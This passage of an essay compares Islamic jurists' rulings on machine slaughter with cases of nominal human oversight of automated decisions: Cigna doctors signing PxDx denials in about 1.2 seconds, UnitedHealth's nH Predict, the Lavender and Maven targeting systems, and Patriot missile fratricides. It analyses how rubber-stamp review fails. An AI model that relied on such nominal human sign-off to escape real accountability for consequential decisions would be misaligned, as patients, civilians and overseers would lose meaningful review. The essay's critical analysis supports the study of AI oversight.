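A jurist's permission also depends on what he knows about the machine. In its 1997 resolution the Academy forbade electric stunning of poultry because many birds die of it before the blade reaches them. But ul Haq calls stunning almost inevitable in machine slaughter, since a struggling bird spoils the cut. Faraz ibn Adam's questioner complains that some muftis approve the machine and condemn stunning because nobody told them the machine is used with stunning. Usmani, who visited plants, says many do not stun the birds. If the questioner is right about the plants in Britain,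 those muftis approved machine slaughter without stunning, which did not exist there. The Council returned to the subject at Doha, but the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 263 (8/26) Stunning Birds and Animals Before Slaughter* (2025) only postpones a ruling until there is more research.

### The man beside the blade

Some plants try to keep the words without slowing the line by playing a recording, engraving "Bismillah" on the blade, or painting it on a wall that the birds pass. Ibn Uthaymin called the practice ignorance when a visitor told him about a quail farm with such a wall, and he told the visitor to send a signed report to the fatwa authorities. Other plants pay a man to stand next to the blade and recite.

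Usmani saw this in Canada and raised three objections. First, only the slaughterer's words count, and the man beside the blade is not the slaughterer, because he did not start the machine, turn the blade or bring the birds to it. Second, he cannot keep pace, since many chickens reach the blade within a few seconds. Third, he gets distracted and has to go to the toilet. Usmani watched the man in the Canadian plant leave his post for half an hour or more, and at 140 birds a minute, 4,200 chickens pass the blade in half an hour.

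Better staffing would only ensure that someone is always reciting. Al-Kawthari describes plants with two production lines, each with one man reciting and another looking for birds that the blade has missed. A fifth man covers breaks, lunches and prayers. Al-Kawthari still compares the man reciting to a person who happens to walk past while someone else slaughters an animal.

IslamQA is more lenient about the machine than either of them because it accepts a single invocation from the operator. But when a reader asked about a British plant where five men stood reciting, it called the practice a waste of time that should stop. Jurists who disagree about whether the meat is lawful therefore agree that the reciter contributes nothing. His oversight is purely nominal, because the machine would kill the next chicken in the same way if he fell silent.

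By contrast, the man who stands just after the blade with a knife can change what happens to a particular bird. Ul Haq requires at least one such man, who must look at every bird and cut any that the blade missed, saying God's name over each. If the blade has killed a bird by cutting its stomach, an inspector must take it off the line. With an error rate of five to ten per cent, a line running at 140 birds a minute would give the slaughterman and inspector seven to fourteen birds to deal with every minute, which is hard work.

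Certificates can be as meaningless as the recitation. Usmani's book includes a report by a professor who toured slaughterhouses in Brazil in 1978. Importing countries wanted proof of Islamic slaughter, so a chicken company there paid the head of a nearby Islamic organisation ten per cent of the shipping cost to sign statements that the meat met the rules. By then, Saudi Arabia's Board of Senior Scholars had begun sending its own people to foreign plants. After reading their reports, Usmani concluded that nobody should believe the labels.

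Al-Kawthari answered a question about a woman in Canada whose relatives kept eating machine-slaughtered chicken because they thought any sin would fall on the body that certified it. He replied that each person must look into a certifier's claims before eating. A Muslim may normally assume that another Muslim's meat is lawful, so this duty seems to begin when there is a reason for doubt. But the relatives could not transfer their responsibility to the certifier, just as a ruler cannot transfer his to a minister.

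Usmani proposes replacing the blade with about four Muslim workers, who take turns cutting throats as the chickens go by, each saying God's name over every bird he cuts. The machine does everything else. He says that a large plant on Réunion tried this and lost no output, and that a bigger one near Durban adopted it too. He also suggested it to the managers of the Canadian plant, who were willing to do it if local Muslims asked, but the Muslim organisation that certified their meat turned it down.

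Usmani does not give the speed of the line in Réunion. At 140 birds a minute, each of four men would have to say the words and cut every 1.7 seconds, nearly twice the pace that al-Ashqar thought exhausting. It would take seven men to slow each man to al-Ashqar's pace of one bird every three seconds, and more to let anyone rest. Human slaughter may well be practical on a fast line, but not as cheaply as Usmani's example suggests. Ul Haq also recommends this method, and admits that it may cost slightly more.

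### Releasing a hunting dog

Hunting is the best precedent for letting one invocation cover many deaths. The Qur'an (5:4) permits Muslims to eat what their trained hunting animals catch. The hunter says God's name when he releases the dog, not when the prey dies, and the dog may run for a long time and kill several animals. Ibn Qudamah, the Hanbali jurist, explains that the hunter cannot say the words over a wild animal he does not control, so they apply to his dog or arrow instead. He may eat what the dog catches even if he had a different animal in mind, but he may not eat an animal he shoots with a different arrow from the one he said the words over.

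A slaughtering machine is like a hunting dog in that the person who sets it going may be far away when it kills. IslamQA uses this similarity to reject Ibn Uthaymin's requirement that the operator specify a batch of chickens, arguing that a hunter does not have to specify his prey.

Usmani hesitates to borrow the hunter's rule because jurists distinguish the *forced slaughter* of an animal that nobody can catch from the *voluntary slaughter* of one already under control, and they do not normally apply the rules of the first to the second. A chicken hanging from a hook is already under control. He still sees a case for borrowing the rule, because there are more Muslims to feed and too few slaughterers, and because Islamic law tends to give way where a rule causes hardship. But he is not convinced. He put the argument to other scholars for discussion and issued no fatwa based on it, mainly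 because workers with knives could do the job instead.

His reason for holding back would apply to other machines too. The law excuses the hunter because he cannot practically speak over each animal, so a plant that could hire seven men has a weak claim to the same excuse. A zakat office is more like the plant than the hunter, because its applications are all on its own computers, where an officer could open any of them.

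The hunter's freedom also has limits. His dog must be trained. Adi ibn Hatim, a companion of the Prophet, asked what to do if he found a second dog with his own and could not tell which had made the kill. The Prophet told him not to eat it, because Adi had said God's name only over his own dog. According to a Hanafi manual that ul Haq quotes, one invocation covers everything the dog catches, but only while the dog is still on the course the hunter sent it on.

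If the analogy did extend to AI, a director who relied on it would need a system the office had tested, a record of which program made each decision, and a way to notice when the program started doing a different job. A supplier replacing the model overnight would be like someone swapping the arrow after the archer had said the words.

### The operator and the electricity

An invocation at the switch is useful only if the person at the switch is the slaughterer. Whether he is depends on the earlier distinction between the direct agent, who produces a result himself, and the indirect cause, who only sets up the conditions for it. A man who cuts a chicken's throat with a knife is clearly the direct agent, but two muftis whose arguments Faraz ibn Adam summarises disagreed about whether a man who presses a button is one too.

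Mufti Mahmood of Pakistan held that the operator who presses the button only removes an obstacle to the electricity, and the electricity's force does the cutting. The slaughter therefore belongs to the electricity, which cannot be a Muslim or say God's name, so the meat is unlawful. Scholars who agree with him offer two comparisons. In the first, a non-Muslim whose slaughter would not count holds a knife over an animal while somebody grips his hand. A Muslim says God's name and frees the hand, and the non-Muslim cuts. In the second, a knife hangs from a rope above the animal's throat, and a Muslim says God's name and cuts the rope. These scholars say the Muslim has not slaughtered the animal in either case, because the non-Muslim's own strength made the cut in the first and the weight of the knife made it in the second.

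Mufti Rasheed Ahmed replied that pressing a button creates something new. An obstacle can hold back only a cause that already exists, such as the weight of the hanging knife. Until the operator presses the button, two pieces of metal are apart and no current can reach the blade. Rasheed Ahmed compared this to a fire creeping along the ground. Someone who lifts away a metal sheet blocking the fire has removed an obstacle. But if the fire has stopped for lack of fuel and someone puts fuel in front of it, that person has directly made it spread. The operator is like the person who adds fuel, so he is the direct agent.

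This distinction is weak because the power station is already supplying voltage to the open switch, so the gap between the two pieces of metal could just as well be called an obstacle. It would be odd if whether a chicken is lawful to eat depended on which description of the switch we chose.

Mufti Khalid Saifullah avoids that problem. He accepts that the electric current is the direct agent. Under the usual maxim, the current would then be responsible, but a lifeless thing cannot be responsible for anything, so responsibility goes back to the nearest human being, the operator. Ul Haq reasons likewise. Al-Qudah reached a similar result for AI by treating the human as the direct agent. Khalid Saifullah is more candid, since he admits that the person did not do the act and holds him responsible because nobody else can be.

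Siraj Desai, a South African mufti, ruled on a machine that gives the operator more control. In Askmufti.co.za's *I have a question in regards to the machine operated knife*, the blade turns only while a Muslim holds down a button. The plant slaughters by hand and uses this machine for the one or two birds in a hundred that the men miss. Desai allows it if the operator presses the button separately for each bird, says God's name as he presses, and stops the blade before the next bird. He requires a separate press and stop for each bird because a slaughterer must have full control of his instrument. On this ruling, electricity may supply the force as long as a person starts every cut. Mahmood's argument would presumably rule out even this machine, since the current still moves the blade.

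Desai's machine has a human in the loop. An ordinary AI system has no button for a person to press, because it starts work on each file as it arrives. Its decisions would still belong to the person who set it running, by Khalid Saifullah's reasoning. By Mahmood's, they would belong to the system itself, which cannot answer for them, and that would be a reason not to run it at all.

### From chickens to applicants

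These rulings decide whether the rite is valid and people may eat the meat, which is a separate question from whether anyone is morally answerable. If a slaughterer forgets the invocation, the Academy accepts the meat and IslamQA does not, but neither accuses him of wronging anyone. An officer who forgets to open a widow's file has wronged her, whether or not the refusal is legally valid. Al-Kawthari also points out that meat, unlike most things, is presumed unlawful until someone shows that it is lawful. The Academy's resolution on AI started from a presumption of permission, so a jurist who demands a human act for every chicken need not demand one for every automated decision.

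Usmani's four men also do not judge whether each chicken deserves to die. They could cut every throat that came past and still satisfy his rule, provided they said God's name each time. An office that copied this arrangement would get a signature on every file without anyone thinking about the case, as already happens with the two officers and their 300 files. The per-decision view requires a person to weigh each case, which even the strictest ruling on slaughter does not.

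The lenient rulings are no easier to transfer to AI. Twelve hours of cutting can plausibly count as a single act because the blade does the same thing to every neck. If it misses, a worker can see the uncut bird and cut it by hand. An AI system that reads 600 applications weighs different facts in each, such as a debt in one family and an illness in another. A director who authorizes it in the morning has approved a way of deciding but has not seen the decisions. If the system wrongly refuses the widow's application, the refusal looks the same in the log as the correct ones.

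## Insurance denials signed by doctors in seconds

Patients in the United States have accused Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, of having its doctors sign denials that no doctor had considered. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, and Cigna employs doctors, known as medical directors, to do this. ProPublica reporters, working with The Capitol Forum, saw internal Cigna records for *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). They found that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 through a system named PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

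### How PxDx works

The name is short for "procedure to diagnosis". Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna brought in to look for savings, and his team listed tests and treatments along with the illnesses that justify each one. After treating a patient, a doctor sends Cigna a bill with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis. The software pays the claim if the two match on the list, and otherwise sends it to a medical director, who signs the refusal.

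Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took ten seconds to sign fifty. The average of 1.2 seconds per claim could therefore come from a doctor spending a minute on a batch of fifty without looking at each claim.

Under the usual procedure, a nurse screens a claim and a medical director then reviews it, which former executives said can cost a few hundred dollars per refusal. Paying small bills was therefore cheaper than refusing them until PxDx lowered the cost of a refusal. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, having previously paid for every one of these tests without review. Its staff estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Cigna added the test, although its staff also expected the change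 to "create a negative customer experience".

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of the PxDx refusals, for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although doctors normally need a test to find one. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his file and ruled in his favour, and Cigna paid.

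### Cigna's answer

Cigna says its critics have misunderstood what PxDx is for. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described it as a way to speed up payment for a small number of fairly cheap procedures. In a fuller reply on its website, Cigna says that there are about fifty of these procedures and that the software automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks. If that share also held in early 2022, the 300,000 refusals came out of roughly five million claims. Cigna adds that patients have already been treated by the time the software checks their claims, that doctors in its network should not bill them for what it refuses to pay, and that a doctor can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. It also complained that the article had described refusals to pay as refusals of care, which ProPublica denied in a follow-up.

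The 94 per cent figure is a fair point, and nobody seems to want a doctor to approve each payment. But the figure doesn't show that PxDx sped anything up. Cigna was already paying for every nerve test without review, so for that test the list could only add refusals. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, made the same objection about the system as a whole.

The matching itself is easier to defend. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* points out that many insurers have rules about which diagnoses justify which tests, as does Medicare, the public programme for older Americans. It also notes that ProPublica never established which diagnosis codes van Terheyden's doctor had sent. Muney told ProPublica that the system simply found claims Cigna had a right to refuse.

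Even if he was right about nearly all of them, a doctor who signed them unread would still be at fault by the standard of the hadith of the three judges. A defender of the authorization view could reply that the people to ask are those who wrote PxDx, not the doctors. PxDx is a table of codes, so its writers can explain any refusal it produces, which the zakat director could not do for the widow. Instead of sending patients a letter with a medical director's signature, Cigna could have told them that its software had refused the bill because of a particular code, and named an executive who answered for the list.

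A former official who helped conceive the system told ProPublica that executives thought it might fall into a legal grey zone, so they sent the idea to Cigna's lawyers, who approved it. Patients didn't see the names of the people who authorized the system. Van Terheyden's letter carried the name of Cheryl Dopke, who had signed about 60,000 refusals in one month.

### The arithmetic of individual review

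At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, which is two and a half weeks' work for one doctor. At five minutes each, they take 25,000 hours. A doctor who works 160 hours a month has 320 hours in two months, so Cigna would have needed about 78 doctors doing nothing else. In general:

*reviewers needed = decisions × minutes per review ÷ minutes available per reviewer*

For 300,000 refusals in two months, the formula gives these results:

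| Time per review | Total hours | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.3 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 16 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 | 78 |
| 15 minutes | 75,000 | 234 |

An insurer that promises individual review has to hire reviewers in proportion to its caseload. If the number of decisions doubles and their number stays the same, each decision gets half the time.

The formula can also be reversed to find the most time a reviewer could have spent on each claim. According to a spreadsheet that the reporters saw, Dopke refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If Dopke had spent all 320 working hours on them, each would have had nine and a half seconds on average. Two colleagues refused more than 80,000 and more than 63,000 in the same period. Even a conscientious doctor could not have read that many files. Cigna knew the numbers because it sent its medical directors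 a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

Muney objected that reviewing each refusal by hand would be an administrative hassle and would mean hiring many more doctors. It would, but Cigna could probably have afforded a short review. If a doctor's time costs $200 an hour, five minutes costs about $17, far less than the $135 that Cigna expected to save on each nerve test. A review that involves asking for the patient's records costs much more, perhaps a few hundred dollars, as an ordinary refusal does. Cigna would then spend less by paying the bill, as it used to.

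Cigna could instead have checked a random sample, as the zakat office might. The same 100 hours would have covered 1,200 five-minute reviews, or one in every 250 refusals. Appeals are a poor substitute. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx refusal, and Howrigon said insurers know that many patients will grumble and pay a bill of this size.

### Pressing the button

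Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna's lawyers argued that the company had kept this promise, because the patients' own complaint described doctors using the software. The argument resembles Mufti Rasheed Ahmed's view that the man who presses the button on a slaughtering machine has slaughtered the chicken.

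In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd held that a plan requiring a medical director's decision does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also rejected Cigna's defence under a California statute that lets only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, refuse a request on grounds of medical necessity. He wrote that, on the patients' account, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

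At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' facts are true, so Drozd has not found that Cigna's doctors behaved this way. The law firm Reed Smith thinks he effectively ruled on the merits anyway, because he rejected Cigna's reading of the plan. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate, without offering another, and say that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

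Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits. He also dismissed the claims about PxDx from three of the six plaintiffs because Cigna showed that it had not used PxDx on their bills. The remaining claims are that Cigna breached its duty to plan members and broke California's unfair competition law.

By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked that the patients have until 29 October 2026 to request permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than four and a half years after ProPublica's article. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

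### Staff who must match a prediction

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, alleges that staff were pressured to follow a tool called nH Predict. As Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, the tool compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. The insurer's subsidiary naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. Potter takes these details from reporting by the news site STAT.

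If that is right, an employee could have spent an hour with a patient's file, concluded that the patient needed another week, and still had a strong reason to end the care on the predicted day. Hiring more reviewers would not help, because these employees may have lacked the power to act on their judgment. The formula measures only whether they have time to form one.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. A magistrate judge left that question for later in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), but ordered the company to hand over records on the pay, performance reviews and discipline of the staff who recommend how much care to cover. The company must also disclose who sits on its internal AI Review Board and how the board oversaw the tool. The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial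 rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase fits the patients' account, but it doesn't show which of the extra denials were wrong.

Potter traces the "90 per cent error rate" that circulates online to the complaint, which alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed refusals were reversed but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate could be much lower among refusals that were not appealed. Under the same court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027.

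### What the state laws require

California tightened its rules with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025 and bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make the decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A doctor who signs fifty refusals in ten seconds has not met this requirement. The law applies to reviews both before and after treatment. It covers AI, algorithms and "other software" tools, so an insurer gains little by arguing that its system is not an algorithm.

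Laws elsewhere differ in how much they ask of the human:

- In Texas, since September 2025, an automated system may not make a decision to refuse care, even in part.
- In Maryland, since October 2025, AI may not replace the role of a health care provider in the decision.
- In Nebraska, since January 2026, AI may not be the sole basis for a refusal on medical grounds.
- In Arizona, since July 2026, a medical director must individually review each refusal on medical grounds and exercise independent medical judgment.

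Arizona's law is the closest to the per-decision view. Nebraska's is the easiest to satisfy with nominal oversight, since an insurer could argue that once a doctor signs, the software's recommendation is no longer the sole basis for the decision. Federal law also limits the reach of state laws. It largely exempts health plans that employers fund themselves from state insurance rules, and in the nH Predict case it overrode several of the patients' state claims because their plans were part of Medicare.

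None of these five laws sets a minimum time for a review or limits how many refusals a doctor may sign. California requires insurers to explain the clinical reasons for a refusal in writing, but a written explanation is weak evidence that a doctor had such reasons. Cigna's lawyers say that its PxDx letters already gave the specific reasons for each refusal and the coverage policy behind it, and software can add both automatically. Requiring doctors to note what they read in the patient's file, and why they agreed with the software, would be harder to satisfy without opening the file.

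It is too early to tell whether the laws have changed how doctors review claims. Arizona's has been in force for only five months, and none of the five makes insurers publish the number of refusals each doctor signs. The public learned Cigna's numbers only because reporters saw an internal spreadsheet. If regulators had each doctor's count, they could check a promise of individual review by dividing the doctor's working hours by the number of refusals. At five minutes each, a doctor working 160 hours a month can review 1,920 refusals, about a thirtieth of the number Dopke signed.

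## Approving targets and supervising automatic weapons

The case for checking each decision looks stronger in war than in insurance, because a mistaken air strike kills people before anyone can object, while patients could appeal the refusals that Cigna's doctors signed. Armed forces sometimes put an officer "in the loop" to approve each target that software proposes, and sometimes put a crew "on the loop" to supervise a weapon that fires by itself. Under the per-decision view, only approval is enough, but approval has failed at least as badly as supervision.

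### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024), which could not verify their account, reports that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with militants. People with high scores became possible targets, and at one point the list had as many as 37,000 names.

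A human still had to authorize each bombing. In the passages that Longreads (2024) reprinted, one officer recalls that staff normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that the person was male. The army did not require them to check why Lavender had marked someone or to examine the underlying intelligence, even though they knew that about one marking in ten was an error.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the error rate held across the list, 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The check would have caught any women among them but none of the men. Fortune mentions that the data behind Lavender included some Palestinian civil defence workers, and a male rescue worker with a high score would have passed the check.

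This oversight was nominal, but the people who authorized the system apparently knew a good deal about it. According to Abraham, the army approved wholesale use of the list about two weeks into the war, after staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. A zakat director who measured a system's error rate before switching it on would have done much of what knowing authorization requires. The authorization view can therefore be used to identify who should answer for Lavender, but it needs a further rule to explain why nobody should have authorized a system with that error rate for killing people.

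The Israeli army disputes the account. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the army's position is that the computer's data is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions. In a statement to the *Guardian*, the army denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts must examine each target independently.

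The figures of 20 seconds, 37,000 people and 10 per cent appear in many other places, including Nover's *Israel’s lethal AI*, but they all come from the same six officers, as reported by +972 and the *Guardian*. Their repetition is therefore not further evidence that they are right. The army and the officers agree that a person approved each attack. They disagree about what that person did before approving it, and a rule that requires only approval would not settle which of them had described good practice.

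### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States used AI in targeting on a larger scale in the war on Iran, which it and Israel began on 28 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and suggested munitions.

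The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month, as O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. A thousand a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because American planners had reviewed targets before the war started. In a statement quoted in Briefly's *The Pentagon Is Using Palantir AI to Bomb Thousands of Targets*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, praised AI tools for turning hours or days of work into seconds and promised that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot.

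On the first morning, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. Other counts range from 156 to 175.

The school stood beside, or within, a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and American records still listed the building as a military site. A *Washington Post* analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), shows separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and flagged them. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, the analyst used a tool not linked to the official target database,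 so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry.

EconoTimes reports in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) that people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven used the building's old label and recommended the site for attack on the first day. Some of Cooper's staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

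Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). It may be right in one sense, because the error in the database was years old and a planner working from a paper list could have bombed the same building. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who blame people. But a tool that cuts the preparation of target lists from hours to minutes also leaves less time for someone to notice signs of a school, such as a playground.

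The evidence is strongest for the stale database entry, which both satellite images and several newspapers' sources support. The military also clearly used Maven for targeting on the first day. The claims that Maven recommended the school, and that staff trusted it too much, come from anonymous people describing an unpublished review. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows who approved this target, how long they took or what they saw. According to The Decoder, commanders can ask for a check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone did so here.

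The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is even less certain. The Decoder reports that Claude is embedded in Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Iran Herald's *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'*, a text from the Russian state broadcaster RT, reports that Amodei said the strike did not cross the company's limits on military use. One of those limits rules out fully autonomous weapons, so human approval is enough to keep a strike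 within it.

The retired general David Petraeus also believes that a human made the final decision at Minab. They are probably both right, but that settles very little. If the officer's screen showed only a false description of the building, the officer could approve or refuse the strike but had no way to judge it.

Spending an hour reviewing each of the month's 13,000 targets would have taken only about 54 officers working eight hours a day. Crootof (2026) writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the Pentagon had earlier hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, but eliminated their positions under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The extra hour would have helped only if the reviewers had looked at recent images as well as the database.

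Nobody has yet answered for the Iran school strike. The military had evidence almost immediately that missiles had hit the school site, a US official told the Associated Press (2026), but more than 120 days later the government had not directly accepted blame. The government had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the neighbouring base, according to Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of the investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a publication date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials meant to wait until after the elections of 3 November. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

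Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks the answer afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. Al-Mawardi required a caliph to check what his minister had done without asking him. A secret inquiry can still correct the database, but the families of the dead have received no account from anyone.

### What the Patriot crews saw

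Crootof compares Minab with a disaster in 1988, when the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had shown the airliner with the symbol of a fighter jet, and the crew believed the symbol over other data on their screens. Crootof attributes this to automation bias. In 2003, crews of the Patriot, a more automatic American air defence system, had similar trouble.

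A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control van. Software in the van classifies everything the radar detects and displays it as symbols on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, the crew must give the command to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever it classifies as a threat unless the crew stops it. Cummings (2006) writes in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that operators have ten seconds to veto.

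On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The operators were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that they had about a minute to decide. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired.

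The board found fault well beyond the van:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because the designers had drawn on missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq might have.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.
- The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew had a poorer picture of the airspace.
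- The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms.

The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. The crew gave the command to fire, so a human approved this shot, but the software had already classified the target for them.

Ten days later, a Patriot unit fired without anyone deciding to. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, describes how the unit saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile while its launchers were on standby. An officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, meaning only to be prepared, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. There was no ballistic missile. The Patriots hit an American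 F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The crew could have stopped the system if they had known that the order would set it off.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, which had gone well, and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, or about 4,500 for each engagement. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile, half of its alarms would be false, and a crew trained to trust alarms would shoot down friendly aircraft as often as enemy missiles. The board observed that the army had designed Patriot's largely automatic procedures for heavy missile attacks. It recommended better identification of aircraft, better links between batteries, and more involvement and control by the operators.

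More human control is hard to achieve. John Hawley, a psychologist who spent much of his career studying Patriot crews for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are very bad at watching a machine for long stretches and then stepping in within seconds. A crew may have ten seconds to recognise an error after weeks in which the system made none.

The Patriot crews had a better excuse than the officers in Gaza. An incoming missile's speed limits how long a crew can take to decide, and a crew that waits too long may die. The crews' excuse is something like the hunter's for not speaking over each animal. The officers using Lavender spent 20 seconds on each name because the army wanted many targets quickly, much as a poultry plant chooses the speed of its line.

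### Guns that fire at drones

Cheap attack drones have made automatic fire more attractive. The US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that can search for incoming missiles, track them and shoot without further orders, has been on ships since 1980. Newer guns are built to shoot down drones. Ukraine's Sky Sentinel, a turret that its developers presented in 2025, uses AI to find and aim at drones with little human help. The American company Allen Control Systems makes a similar turret called Bullfrog. The company told *Wired* in 2024 that a person approves each engagement, but that the turret could work without human approval if the government wanted.

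How much human approval is practical depends on the target's speed. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last 1,500 metres to a gun in five seconds. A Shahed, the Iranian-designed drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, flies at roughly 185 kilometres an hour and covers the same distance in about 29 seconds. An operator could approve shots at one Shahed, but probably not at ten that arrive together. The usual target is unmanned, so most mistakes only waste ammunition. But the Tornado's crew died because software had classified their aircraft as unmanned, and the software in an anti-drone gun could make the same mistake with a helicopter.

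Weapons that choose human targets raise the harder problem. Activists say armed drones that can strike on their own have already appeared in some conflicts, though not widely (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

### The American directive and the Geneva talks

American policy does not require anyone to approve each shot. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, permits autonomous weapons, defined as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that this judgment may concern how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and that what is appropriate varies with the weapon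 and the setting.

The main procedural safeguard is a review by senior officials, who must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden attack do not need this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for other weapons in urgent cases. The 2023 version was still current at the end of February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in announcing an agreement to supply the Pentagon.

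The directive is essentially an authorization rule that requires named offices to sign. It applies to weapons, so it covers a Patriot in automatic mode. It probably does not cover Maven, which reportedly put a school on a target list, because Maven only recommends targets for people to approve.

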